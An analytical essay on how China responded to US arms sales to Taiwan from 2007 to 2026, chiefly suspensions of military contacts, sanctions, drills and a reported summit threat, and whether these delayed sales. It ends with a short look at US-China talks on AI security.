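In April 2006 Bush and Hu discussed having the commander of China's nuclear missile force visit his American counterparts, but the general declined to set a date. Wang Jianwei (2009) wrote in *The United States and New Dynamics in Cross-Strait Relations* that talks had resumed that year at American urging, while the Chinese military was still reluctant to restore full contacts. Campbell's point that China benefits from uncertainty about its forces also appears in the Hudson Institute's *Opaqueness at Heart of Chinese Military's U.S. Strategy*. The PLA wants Washington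 to believe that a war over Taiwan would bring heavy losses, but it does not want Americans to measure its forces accurately.

Secrecy cannot explain everything the PLA refused in 2010, though. Sending officers to a conference at the US Naval War College would have revealed little about Chinese forces, and accepting a briefing on American nuclear policy even less. In 1998, the PLA had been eager to watch American troops train. It wanted to learn about the American military without showing much of its own, so a general suspension had disadvantages for the PLA too.

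China's leaders, rather than the PLA on its own, probably decided to suspend contacts. Finkelstein describes tight central control over the PLA's dealings with foreigners, and says that even the Central Military Commission may have to coordinate some decisions with other party and government bodies. In January 2010 the Foreign Ministry announced the halt in military exchanges together with measures that did not involve the PLA, such as sanctions on companies. Gates said in June 2011 that he did not think the PLA was disobeying China's leaders, only that it did not regularly keep them informed. The PLA may still have welcomed the suspensions and been slow to end them.

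### Why the US Navy, and why not Taiwan?

Kan points out that China retaliated particularly against the US Navy, the service that most favored engagement with the PLA. Her best evidence is from November 2007, when China turned American warships away from Hong Kong. The pattern is weaker in 2010, when China let the *Nimitz* into Hong Kong and refused visits by groups from all the services.

A desire for leverage could explain why China suspended contacts with its best friends in the American military, who had the most reason to argue for resuming them. The PLA did try to use such people. At the first Sanya Initiative meeting in 2008, it asked the retired American commanders to help with its objections to the Taiwan Relations Act, the Pentagon's report and the limits on military contacts. In 2009 Bill Owens, who led the American group, published an article opposing the act. In November 2010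 a member of the Central Military Commission asked another group, led by a retired admiral, to use its "personal influence" on military ties.

But the Navy was also a convenient target for a protest. It regularly asked to send ships to Hong Kong, and China could refuse easily and visibly. The PLA's desire for secrecy explains the refusals less well, because a port call mainly lets the hosts look at the visiting ship. The idea that trust must come before contact also doesn't explain why China would single out one service.

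Kan also notes that China did not punish Taiwan for requesting or buying the weapons. Wang counts nine agreements between Beijing and Taipei in about the first year after they resumed talks in June 2008, a period that included most of the first suspension. In the summer of 2010, during the second suspension, they signed a trade agreement that cut tariffs.

If China had been determined to stop the sales, it would probably have put pressure on Taiwan, which had to sign for the weapons and pay for them. China could have threatened Taiwan's new flights, tourists and trade with the mainland, but it did not. The PLA's preference for secrecy and for trust before contact cannot explain this restraint, because both preferences concern its dealings with foreign armed forces. The suspensions make most sense as chiefly a protest. China's leaders objected to the sales but cared more about improving relations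 with Taipei, and suspending military contacts with the United States let them show their anger without risking that improvement.

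## Whether the suspensions changed US arms sales

The suspensions may have satisfied China's leaders as a protest even if Washington went on selling arms as before. Some American critics argued that the suspensions had achieved much more, and that fear of Beijing's anger now influenced which arms the United States sold to Taiwan and when.

Neither suspension made Washington withdraw a sale. But the gaps between notifications grew longer, and Taiwan did not get the submarines or new F-16 fighters it had requested. The suspensions cannot fully explain this, because Washington was already delaying sales and refusing the F-16 request before October 2008.

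### Both packages went ahead

In 2009, while the US and Chinese militaries were restoring contacts, Taiwan signed a contract for the Apache helicopters in the 2008 package. The sale of Black Hawks in the 2010 package was not canceled either, and in November 2012 Taiwan's deputy defense minister was still planning how to divide them between the army and the Interior Ministry. The Congressional Research Service puts US arms agreements with Taiwan at $6.5 billion for 2008–2011, up from $1.0 billion in the previous four years. Much of that increase came because Taiwan's legislature had finally approved the money, but China's protests evidently did not stop Washington and Taipei from signing contracts.

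Most complaints in Congress were that the president had sold too little and waited too long. On the day of the 2008 notifications, Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Bush of keeping Congress "in the dark" about his policy. Senator John McCain said the sales had been on hold for too long and urged Bush to reconsider the submarines and F-16s.

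### The notifications from 2007 to 2011

These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's list of major government-to-government sales. They are the values of proposed sales, not of what Taiwan finally bought.

| Year | Dates of notification | Programs | Total value | Days since previous notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | February 28, August 8, September 12, November 9 | 5 | $3,717 million | 58 (September 12 to November 9) |
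| 2008 | October 3 | 6 | $6,463 million | 329 |
| 2009 | None | 0 | $0 | |
| 2010 | January 29 | 5 | $6,392 million | 483 |
| 2011 | September 21 | 3 | $5,852 million | 600 |

The value of the sales did not fall much after the suspensions. In September 2011 the Obama administration pointed out that its two packages came to about $12.25 billion, almost 80% of what Bush had notified to Congress in eight years. But the wait between packages grew longer each time, as one would expect if Chinese anger was making Washington delay sales.

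### The hold of 2008

For most of Bush's presidency, the main cause of delay was Taiwan's failure to fund the purchases. Its government asked for a special arms budget of $18 billion in 2004 and cut the request to $9 billion in 2005, but the legislature never passed it. A lack of funding does not explain delays after December 2007, when the legislature funded most of the pending programs.

Washington then stopped sending notifications. Deputy Secretary of State John Negroponte told a Senate committee in May 2008 that the administration had not taken the next steps. In June a Pentagon official denied any decision to put the sales "in abeyance". But *Could US End Arms Sales to Taiwan* (Minnick, 2008) reports that on July 16 Admiral Keating said at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that there had been no significant recent sales and that this was "administration policy". The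 next day the State Department told a congressman that it was still reviewing eight "highly complex" weapons programs, including one for aircraft spare parts.

Keating also said that the Chinese had "made clear to me their concern over any arms sales to Taiwan", which Tellis (2008) took as an explanation for the freeze. Keating's other argument was that American military strength in the region made the sales less urgent, though the Taipei Times (2008) reported signs that his own command disagreed with the freeze.

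Taipei also wanted a delay. Minnick reports that it had asked Washington to hold the notifications until its talks with Beijing ended on June 14. The Cato Institute's *US Keeps Taiwan Arms Length* attributes American reluctance to fear of spoiling Taiwan's best chance in eight years to improve relations with China. This explains the delay in the spring but not the 111 days between the end of the talks and the notifications. The Congressional Research Service gives the Beijing Olympics, held that August, as one reason Bush kept refusing the F-16 request. The Games may have delayed the other sales too.

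Bush finally notified Congress of the arms sales on the last day of its session, which lawmakers had extended to pass a bank bailout. China's refusals of late 2007 may have made him more cautious, but military contacts had recovered by February 2008, so there was no existing suspension to end. If he was worried about China's military response, he was trying to avoid a new suspension.

### The wait until January 2010

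Bush left part of Taiwan's arms request for his successor. He put off the Black Hawk helicopters and left out three of the seven Patriot firing units that Taiwan wanted. The US-Taiwan Business Council, whose members include American companies with business in Taiwan, thought his administration had built the package to fit a dollar figure (*Special Commentary*, 2008). It believed he had put off the Black Hawks because the next administration would find them uncontroversial.

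Obama notified Congress of the Black Hawk and remaining Patriot sales in January 2010, and they made up 92% of his package by value. The 2008 suspension therefore did not persuade Washington to abandon the sales Bush had postponed, although Taiwan had to wait almost 16 months for the notification.

Paal thought the administration had delayed the package in the hope that China would support stronger UN sanctions on Iran in February. China then sent only a junior diplomat to the January 17 meeting on Iran. In Paal's view, waiting no longer seemed useful, and announcing the sale after a vote would have made the two issues look linked. Obama notified Congress 12 days after the meeting. The timing fits this explanation, but Paal had deduced it and wrote that no official would admit it. The administration said it had simply been reviewing the sales.

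Obama's trip to Beijing in November 2009 was another reason to wait, and the suspension itself may have been one too. General Xu did not visit the United States until late October, and a large arms sale that summer would probably have prevented his visit. There is no direct evidence that officials delayed the package for that reason.

Obama was not notably more cautious about selling arms to Taiwan than his predecessors. The National Interest (2015) describes a pattern of presidents announcing large sales late in their presidencies, which Obama broke by selling more than $12 billion worth in 2010 and 2011.

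### The wait until September 2011

The evidence that a suspension delayed sales is better for 2010 but still mixed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration held up three smaller sales from early in the year until the summer. They covered support for an air defense system and upgrades to fighter radars. These were commercial sales, which companies make directly to Taiwan under State Department licenses and which are usually uncontroversial.

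The State Department notified Congress of all three sales on August 10, while China was still refusing senior military contacts. The sales did not stop China from resuming contacts, and less than seven weeks later Michael Schiffer was in Beijing for the talks that began the recovery.

The F-16 upgrade took longer. Taiwan requested it in November 2009, but in September 2010, the month military contacts began to resume, the State Department apparently stopped work on the price data Taiwan needed. People following the program expected a notification early in 2011, probably after Hu's state visit. Obama instead notified Congress on September 21 that year, after Gates, General Chen, Admiral Mullen and Vice President Joe Biden had all made their trips and before another group of summits in November.

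The suspension may have contributed to this delay indirectly. The visits by Gates, Chen and Mullen were due in 2010, but China had postponed them. If Washington wanted to complete them before announcing another sale, postponing them also delayed the sale. But American and Chinese leaders met so often that officials who wanted to delay a sale could nearly always cite an upcoming meeting as a reason.

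China responded less severely to the 2011 package than to the 2010 one, yet the Obama administration did not notify Congress of another sale until December 2015, more than four years later. This is evidence against the theory that suspensions were the main cause of delay.

### Why packages may have made matters worse

In 2002, the Bush administration notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan on four dates. Between October 2008 and September 2011, Bush and Obama notified Congress of 14 government-to-government programs on only three days. The Congressional Research Service objects to calling these groups packages, because the programs were separate and had accumulated.

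By bundling arms sales, Washington could have one quarrel with Beijing instead of several and choose the least damaging time for it. The US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute's *Chinese Reactions to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2012) argues that the practice backfired because the wait for each package gave China time to press Washington to shrink or drop it. The Congressional Research Service also says that the delays raised Beijing's hopes of a compromise and led to harsher warnings. Before the January 2010 notification, Chinese officials and commentators publicly debated for months how to respond, which made a mild response harder to defend at home.

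The two organizations also claim, less convincingly, that holding notifications back for a package violates congressional procedures. The law requires the president to notify Congress before offering Taiwan a major sale, but the rules they cite set no deadline for doing so after a request.

A more regular schedule for arms sales was a popular proposal. A report by the EastWest Institute, a think tank, recommended sending separate notifications to Congress on a "regular, predictable and normalized schedule", according to the Taipei Times (2013). The 2012 study suggested considering a return to annual arms sales talks. In those talks, Taiwan presented its requests together once a year, but the administration sent the resulting notifications to Congress throughout the year.

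China's behavior in 2007 gives this idea some support, since it refused military contacts only after that year's larger notifications. But the largest sales would still have been large if notified separately. The Patriot and Apache sales in the 2008 package were each worth more than the P-3C aircraft sale that had helped provoke the 2007 refusals. Only the other four programs, worth $831 million together, might have avoided a similar response. In 2011 the F-16 upgrade alone accounted for 91% of the package.

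Routine support would have benefited most from being handled separately. The 2011 package included $500 million to continue training Taiwanese F-16 pilots in Arizona, which the United States had done since 1997, and $52 million for spare parts. Neither was a new kind of support, but both had to wait until the F-16 upgrade was approved.

### The submarines

In April 2001 Bush approved the sale of eight diesel-electric submarines, a type the United States no longer built. The US Navy had little enthusiasm for the idea. In 1992 it had warned Congress that building such submarines for export could expose technology from its nuclear-powered ones.

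The two sides then disagreed over most of the terms. In January 2003 the US Navy estimated that the eight submarines would cost $10.5 billion, well above private estimates of perhaps $6 billion to $7 billion. It wanted $333 million to start the program, but Taiwan offered $28.5 million. Taiwan's legislators wanted six of the submarines built in Taiwan, and the Pentagon opposed this. Washington also asked Italy about eight used submarines for about $2 billion, but Taiwan's navy preferred new ones.

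In 2006 the Pentagon agreed that Taiwan could buy a submarine design first, for about $360 million. Taiwan's legislature approved only $61.5 million in December 2007, but the US Navy accepted Taiwan's request the next month. Bush could therefore have included the design in the October 2008 package, but he left it out.

Obama's senior officials decided in January 2010 not to go ahead with the submarine sale, on the grounds that submarines were not "defensive". In public, the administration said it had not ruled the program in or out. Jeff Bader then pointed out to China's ambassador that submarines had been left out, so officials clearly knew this would please Beijing. But the program had been in trouble for years before China suspended contacts in 2008. The suspension may have been one more reason to avoid a sale that the Navy disliked and Taiwan had not fully funded.

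In 2013 the Pentagon said it had still not decided on the 2008 request. The following year Taiwan's defense ministry decided to seek foreign help, through commercial sales, to build four submarines of its own by 2035.

### New F-16s or better old ones

Taiwan began trying to buy 66 F-16C/D fighters in 2006. The Bush administration's reasons for refusing were at first that Taiwan had not yet funded the weapons Bush had already approved and that it was developing cruise missiles that could strike the mainland. President Chen's referendum proposal then made relations worse. Bush also wanted China's help in dealing with the nuclear programs of North Korea and Iran.

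By May 2008 Taiwan had approved money for the other weapons and Chen had left office, but Bush still would not accept the request. This is good evidence that concern about China influenced his decision. The first suspension came five months later, so his refusal doesn't show that the suspensions affected arms sales.

The military case for new fighters became stronger. In February 2010 the Pentagon gave Congress a study that found Taiwan had almost 400 combat aircraft but far fewer could operate. In September 2011 Obama offered to upgrade Taiwan's 145 older F-16A/Bs for $5.3 billion but did not accept the request for new ones.

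Officials argued that the upgraded aircraft would be about as good as new F-16C/Ds, and that Taiwan would have 145 of them instead of 66 new ones. The upgrade cost about $37 million per aircraft, compared with about $71 million for a new fighter, based on Taiwan's estimate of $4.7 billion for all 66.

But Taiwan already had those 145 aircraft, so the upgrade would not replace its worn-out fighters of other types. Work would not begin until 2017, and it would take about 24 F-16s out of service at a time. The administration also did not explain why Chinese missiles counted against new fighters but not against upgraded ones, which would use the same vulnerable airfields.

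A commentary in the Taipei Times (2011) called the upgrade Washington's best option because it would provoke China least. Carpenter, an analyst at the Cato Institute, wrote that American officials had already gotten "a taste of that wrath" in early 2010 and that Beijing had warned of serious damage if they sold new F-16s. He exaggerated the 2010 suspension, which did not end all military contacts, but it was recent enough for officials to have it in mind.

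If the US was trying to avoid provoking China, it did so mainly by withholding new aircraft. The upgrade Obama offered Taiwan after two suspensions still included advanced radars and kits for turning ordinary bombs into guided ones. Bush had refused to sell Taiwan those kits in 2001 and reportedly again in 2005.

Taiwan signed a $3.7 billion agreement for the upgrade in July 2012. Its president put less emphasis on new F-16s that year, and by February 2013 Senator John Cornyn, who supported selling them, was disappointed that Taiwan seemed to have backed off. The House of Representatives voted that June to require the US president to sell Taiwan 66 new F-16s, but the final law did not include the requirement.

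### The effect of expecting a suspension

A suspension comes after a notification, so it can only influence later decisions. China's pressure may also work best when no suspension occurs. If a president decides against selling F-16s because he expects China to retaliate, he sends no notification and China has nothing to retaliate against. A list of suspensions therefore leaves out any sales that Chinese pressure prevented.

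In their 2012 study, the US-Taiwan Business Council and the Project 2049 Institute argued that this fear had become more important than Taiwan's needs, and that American officials typically worried about much worse retaliation than China carried out. The council's members stood to gain from more sales, and Randall Schriver, a longtime critic of military exchanges with China, ran the institute. Still, Keating's remarks in 2008 and Bader's conversation with the ambassador in 2010 show that officials took China's reaction into account. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said that China had received a "heads-up" about the 2011 package, but the administration quickly denied this.

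The suspensions probably helped sustain this fear. If China had done nothing after the 2008 and 2010 packages, American officials would have had less reason to take its next warning seriously. But they also had larger worries than canceled military visits, including Iran, North Korea and presidential summits. No suspension was in force when the 2008 hold and the refusal to sell F-16s began, or when another package was delayed in 2026 after President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing and paused arms sales to Taiwan (Doshi, in *Trump Shouldn’t Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales*).

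## Chinese responses to Taiwan arms sales from 2011 to 2026

After postponing some military contacts in September 2011, China usually responded to US arms sales to Taiwan over the next fifteen years with protests, sanctions on American companies or exercises around Taiwan, rather than the long suspension of contacts that some American officials had feared. It halted talks twice in 2024 and blamed arms sales, but each time it stopped only one kind of meeting. Its broadest suspension of the period, in 2022, followed a politician's visit to Taiwan. In 2026 China reportedly threatened to withhold a meeting with Xi Jinping, which mattered more to an American president than military visits did.

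### September 2011

On September 21, 2011, President Obama notified Congress of a $5.9 billion package, mostly upgrades for Taiwan's F-16s. China postponed selected visits and joint drills but hosted the Defense Consultative Talks (DCT) in Beijing on December 7, which was 77 days after the notification. The talks had taken place 263 days after the 2008 package and 315 days after the 2010 one.

The previous round took place on December 10, 2010, so the 2011 round was on time and the 77 days were not a delay.

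The package was worth only about 8% less than the one in January 2010, so its size cannot explain the milder response. Obama's decision to withhold new F-16s again may have helped. Timing probably mattered too, because Xi, then vice president and Hu Jintao's likely successor, was to visit Washington in February 2012. China had spent the last months of 2010 repairing military relations before Hu's state visit, and after a broad suspension in the autumn of 2011 it would have had to repair them again almost immediately.

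### The later packages

China responded to some of the larger or more contentious sales as follows:

| Notification | Value | Contacts suspended | Length | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | $5.9 billion | Selected visits and drills | DCT held on time, after 77 days | Protests |
| December 2015 | $1.8 billion | None announced | – | Threat of sanctions on companies |
| August 2019 | $8 billion | None announced | – | Threat of sanctions on companies |
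| October 2020 | $1.8 billion | None announced | – | Sanctions on Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Boeing's defense business |
| February 2022 | $100 million | None announced | – | Demand to revoke the sale; sanctions on Lockheed Martin and Raytheon |
| June 2024 | $360 million | Nuclear arms control talks, in July | No end date given | Sanctions on Lockheed Martin units and executives |
| October 2024 | $2.0 billion | Defense ministers' meeting, in November | One meeting | Protests |
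| December 2025 | $11.1 billion | None known | – | Sanctions on 20 companies; large drills around Taiwan |

The August 2019 sale departs furthest from the pattern of 2008 and 2010. Donald Trump's first administration agreed to sell Taiwan 66 new F-16s, the same number that George W. Bush and Obama had declined to sell. The sale was worth more than either of the packages that had led to the long suspensions. China threatened to punish the companies involved but announced no halt to military contacts. Bush and Obama may therefore have overestimated how harshly China would respond to an F-16 sale. But the United States and China were in a trade war in 2019, so China had less goodwill to withdraw than in 2008 or 2010.

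China reacted even more mildly when the aircraft finally arrived. In October 2026, after reports that Taiwan had received the first two and expected the other 64 within the year, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China remained "firmly opposed" to the sales and asked Washington to act prudently. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. arms sales to China's Taiwan region* (2026) mentions no countermeasure. China has consistently protested the decision to sell more strongly than the delivery, even though it is the delivery that changes the military balance.

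Sanctions on companies became China's more usual response. Its January 2010 threat had named no company. In July 2020 China named Lockheed Martin, over a contract to keep Taiwan's Patriot missiles in service, and that October it added Raytheon and Boeing's defense business. Even a fairly small sale of maintenance support for the Patriots in February 2022 led to sanctions. At first China only called on Washington to revoke the deal and stop all military dealings with Taiwan, according to Defense News' *US approves support deal with Taiwan for Patriot missiles* (2022). Two weeks later, it announced sanctions on the two main contractors.

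Beijing could add companies to its sanctions list after every sale, which gave these measures an advantage over suspending military contacts. Once China has canceled a year's visits, it has to restore them before it can cancel them in another protest. The sanctions probably did limited damage to firms that could not sell China weapons anyway, and they did not stop Washington from approving larger arms packages.

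### August 2022: a visit instead of a sale

The broadest suspension of the period began after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on August 2–3, 2022. China fired missiles over and around the island. On August 5 its Foreign Ministry canceled three military channels: calls between regional commanders, the DPCT policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation against drugs and cross-border crime, and stopped helping the United States return illegal immigrants to China.

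In 2008 and 2010, China had also suspended some civilian talks, but only on security subjects such as the spread of weapons. In 2022, it stopped work on problems unrelated to Taiwan or the armed forces.

The climate talks resumed after about three months, when Xi met President Joe Biden in Indonesia. The military talks stayed suspended for about fifteen months after Pelosi's visit, longer than either of the earlier suspensions by almost any measure. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, writes that Chinese forces also became more aggressive toward American forces in the region, and that it took another summit between the two leaders, in late 2023, to end the intercepts and restart the talks.

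Beijing was probably using both the dangerous intercepts and its refusal to talk to show displeasure, since the two ended together after a meeting of the two leaders. The intercepts are therefore not good evidence that suspensions cause accidents. Better communication between officers would not have stopped pilots who were following a policy.

The long suspension also makes China's reaction to arms sales in 2022 and 2023 hard to judge. By the time the Biden administration notified Congress of a $1.1 billion package in September 2022, China had canceled the main military channels and had little left to suspend.

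### Two refusals in 2024

On July 17, 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China had put off a new round of nuclear arms control talks with the United States, and blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan. The most recent sale, in June, was of small attack drones worth about $360 million. The size of a sale no longer reliably predicted China's response, since China had announced no suspension after the far larger F-16 sale of 2019.

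The two governments had held only one round of these talks, in November 2023. American officials had complained in the spring that China would not schedule a second and had not substantively answered their proposals for reducing the risk of nuclear war. China had also avoided talks on nuclear strategy between 2008 and 2011, even in months when other military contacts were going well. It has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has long seen little benefit in discussing them, so it had little interest in the talks even before the arms sales gave it a reason to stop them.

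The suspension still deprived Washington of one of its few opportunities to ask about China's nuclear expansion. But it was a weak way to influence arms sales, because the United States could have canceled the drone sale and still not have gotten a serious discussion of Chinese missiles.

China refused a second time in November, citing arms sales. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had offered to meet his Chinese counterpart, Admiral Dong Jun, during a gathering of Asian defense ministers in Laos. In late October the United States had offered Taiwan radars for up to $828 million and air defense systems for up to $1.16 billion.

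A senior American defense official expressed doubt to reporters that the explanation was sincere. The official said China had given several other reasons for refusing to talk in recent years, including American sanctions, the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon and Pelosi's visit. The Chinese military's leadership was also in turmoil. Dong was the third defense minister in three years, and an anti-corruption purge was under way. It was similarly unclear whether China's stated reason for refusing to receive Robert Gates in June 2010 was the real one.

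China evidently did not use every available means of protest. Xi had met Biden in Peru a few days earlier, after the October sales, and they had discussed Taiwan. Biden said then that officials were talking "at multiple levels" about military matters. Xi's willingness to meet him suggests that China's political leaders did not consider the sales intolerable. The American official in Laos did not know whether the refusal to meet Austin would lead to a wider suspension. Robertson calls the defense minister's role "largely ceremonial", so canceling a meeting with him was the kind of protest David Finkelstein described in 2010, one that China could make at little loss to itself.

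### December 2025: sanctions and drills

Trump's second administration announced $11.1 billion in arms sales to Taiwan in December 2025, the largest package up to then. If China still responded to large sales as it had in 2008 and 2010, it could be expected to suspend military contacts over this one.

On December 26, China's Foreign Ministry announced sanctions on 20 American defense companies and 10 executives. On December 29–30, the PLA held an exercise around Taiwan called Justice Mission 2025. The PLA practiced blockading the island's main ports, Keelung and Kaohsiung, and fired rockets into the waters to the north and southwest. Taiwan counted 130 Chinese military aircraft in 24 hours and expected the drills to affect more than 100,000 air travelers.

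The exercise was the eighth large one around Taiwan since August 2022, and the first whose announced aims included deterring outside powers. China's state-run tabloid *Global Times* linked it to the arms sales. But China was also quarreling with Japan at the time, and had long wanted to intimidate Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, whom it calls a separatist. The PLA had probably begun planning such a large operation before the package became public. The sale may have affected the drill's date and slogans more than the decision to hold it.

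China does not appear to have suspended any military channel over the package. It could have postponed a minor meeting in early 2026 without saying so, since it did not announce the 2008 suspension either. But a halt on the scale of 2008 or 2010 would have been hard to conceal for long, and top-level relations continued, with Xi receiving Trump in Beijing in May 2026, five months after the package. Trump had played down the drills, saying he had "a great relationship" with Xi.

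By choosing drills, China reversed its approach of 2008 and 2010, when it spared Taiwan to protect its ties with Ma Ying-jeou's government. It had no comparable relationship with Lai to protect. The PLA was also much stronger in 2025 and could put on a display that Taiwan, Japan and the United States all had to take seriously. Calling off a visit by American war college students would have been a much weaker protest.

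### The package that did not reach Congress

Taiwan's next package was even larger, at about $14 billion, which is more than the 2008 and 2010 packages combined before adjusting for inflation. According to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026), it includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and an air defense radar, all for a defense network that Taiwan calls the T-Dome. Taiwan's legislature passed a $25 billion defense spending bill in May 2026 that should fund the package, so a lack of money does not explain this delay.

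Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk write in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* that Congress gave its informal approval in January 2026. The formal notification had still not come when they wrote on November 9, although in 2007 it could follow after 20 days.

The administration publicly explained the delay by saying that the United States needed its own munitions. The country had gone to war with Iran in late February, and in May officials said they were checking whether American stocks were sufficient. That concern is reasonable, particularly for Patriot interceptors, but it is less convincing as the whole explanation, because Washington could approve the package now and still put American forces first in the production queue.

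Trump gave another explanation after meeting Xi in May, when he called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" and said that he had discussed them with Xi in detail. Such a discussion is hard to reconcile with Reagan's assurance to Taipei about not consulting Beijing. Xi had warned Trump at the summit that mishandling Taiwan could bring the two countries into conflict. *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (Wu, 2026) reports that the United States paused the deal after that meeting.

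A week after the summit, Taiwan said that Washington had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June that the package was "under review". On August 4, Representative Michael McCaul, a senior Republican, predicted that Trump would soon send it to Congress and that relations with Beijing would not affect it (Focus Taiwan, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*, 2026), but Trump did not send it that summer.

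### The threat to cancel a summit

Xi was due in Washington for a state visit in late September. On September 12 Japan's Kyodo News reported that China had told the United States it would cancel the leaders' meeting if Washington approved any new arms sales to Taiwan first. The Straits Times' version of the story, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026), attributes this to several unnamed people familiar with US-China relations. China did not make the threat publicly and had not yet announced Xi's trip.

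The threat differed from the suspensions of 2008 and 2010 in two ways that gave China more leverage. First, it came before Trump had notified Congress of the sale, when he could still meet China's demand by doing nothing. Obama would have had to withdraw, in public and under pressure, a package he had already sent to Congress. Second, Trump himself wanted the meeting because, according to Kyodo, he was eager for diplomatic successes before the congressional elections in November. The meetings China withheld in 2010 had mattered mainly to the Pentagon.

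Canceling would have hurt China as well. The two governments were working on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods from each side. The visit also offered Xi prestige. David Sacks notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* that Trump met Xi at the airport, which no US president had done for a visiting head of state other than a pope in more than sixty years. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can know whether Xi would have canceled over an arms sale, because Trump never tested him.

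The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported on September 20 that the two militaries had been discussing better communication channels ahead of the visit. China was apparently threatening the most important meeting while its officers negotiated over how to communicate in a crisis. In 2010, by contrast, it had refused to host the American defense secretary while other parts of the relationship recovered.

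### What the meeting produced

The visit went ahead on September 23–25. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives Beijing's list of the results. The leaders endorsed the tariff cuts, agreed that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI and arranged for two pandas to go to Atlanta. The armed forces promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" and to continue searching for the remains of missing American servicemen in China, which had continued through both of the earlier suspensions.

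Taiwan is not on the list, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that it was not in the American summary either. Xi had urged Trump to keep to the "correct position" of opposing Taiwan's independence. Trump did not explicitly adopt that wording, which goes further than the usual American wording. China therefore got no public concession on Taiwan from the visit. It did have a period without a new arms sale, which required no agreement or announcement.

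The two militaries' Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group then held its annual meeting in Washington on November 2–3. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the PLA's office for dealing with foreign militaries. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), drawing on an American government account, reports that they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, and agreed that practical measures were important. The account does not mention the signing of the memorandum.

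These officials were fairly junior compared with those who had led the DCT. The talks were still worth having, because officers at this level work out the procedures their superiors would need in an emergency. But China accepted the talks while Washington was withholding the arms package, so its acceptance doesn't show whether the working group or the promised memorandum would survive a $14 billion notification.

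Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi also warned of "turbulence" over Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

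### Whether the threat worked

In 2026, the US president held back a large arms package that Taiwan wanted and Congress was ready to accept, an outcome China had failed to get in 2008 and 2010. CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* (2026) described the package as still stalled on November 5, two days after the elections, and no approval appears to have followed by early December.

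The September threat cannot have started the delay, though, because Trump had already let the package wait for about eight months and had paused it after the May summit. At most, the threat helped keep the package from going forward in September. McCaul's prediction in August suggests that it had a real chance of going forward then, although he may have been too optimistic.

The prospect of several summits explains more than China's threat to one of them. Trump and Xi expected to meet four times in 2026. A meeting in Shenzhen in November was to follow the one in Washington in September, and Xi intended to attend the G20 summit in the United States in December. There was always another meeting that a notification might spoil, so China did not need to repeat its threat each time. Ma Chun-wei, a professor at Taiwan's Tamkang University, told Wu that neither side wanted a break with two more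 summits to come, and that they would put the Taiwan issue aside for a while.

So far, the delay under the summit threat has been no longer than delays earlier presidents imposed without one. The hold is the fourth major interruption in 21 years, by the German Marshall Fund's count, after those of 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015. By early December 2026, Taiwan had gone slightly less than a year without a new package on this scale. It had waited 483 days between the packages of 2008 and 2010, and more than four years after 2011.

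Trump has not canceled the sale or stopped older ones. Taiwan's defense minister, Wellington Koo, said in late September that Washington had given no notice of changes to existing sales. Ma calls further sales "inevitable". The Beijing summit still took place five months after the record package of December 2025, which suggests that China can tolerate even a very large sale if enough time passes before the leaders meet.

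Glaser and Munk think China now sees the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of American arms sales, if not a veto. They also warn that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when Washington lifts it, much as Chinese anger built up before the January 2010 notification.

They advise starting with a small group of weapons and proceeding quickly. The administration may be moving that way, since an American official quoted by eNCA said that the chances of splitting the package "have gone way up". Some Taiwanese officials do not mind how Washington divides it as long as the weapons arrive. China's past behavior gives only limited reason to expect a milder response to smaller sales. It let small sales pass in 2007 but halted nuclear talks after a small one in 2024, and its reported threat of September 2026 covered new sales of any size.

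## What the record predicts for US–China talks on AI security

By early December 2026 the United States and China had two official channels on AI. One was a dialogue that is known to have met once, and the other was an agreed channel for reporting AI incidents, about which they had said very little. If Trump sent Taiwan's $14 billion arms package to Congress, China would probably keep both, although it might delay a session of the dialogue. The two militaries' crisis talks seem more at risk. These predictions rest on few cases, and one of the closest is evidence against them, because China suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024.

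### The official channels in December 2026

Official talks on AI began in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them at a summit in California. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised the risks of advanced AI and China's misuse of it, while the Chinese protested American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

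China suspended the nuclear talks two months after the AI talks in Geneva, blaming arms sales to Taiwan, but it announced no suspension of the AI talks. Those talks had no second round, perhaps because the approaching American election discouraged Beijing or because the two sides had little more to say. The lack of a second round is therefore poor evidence of whether the arms sales affected the AI talks.

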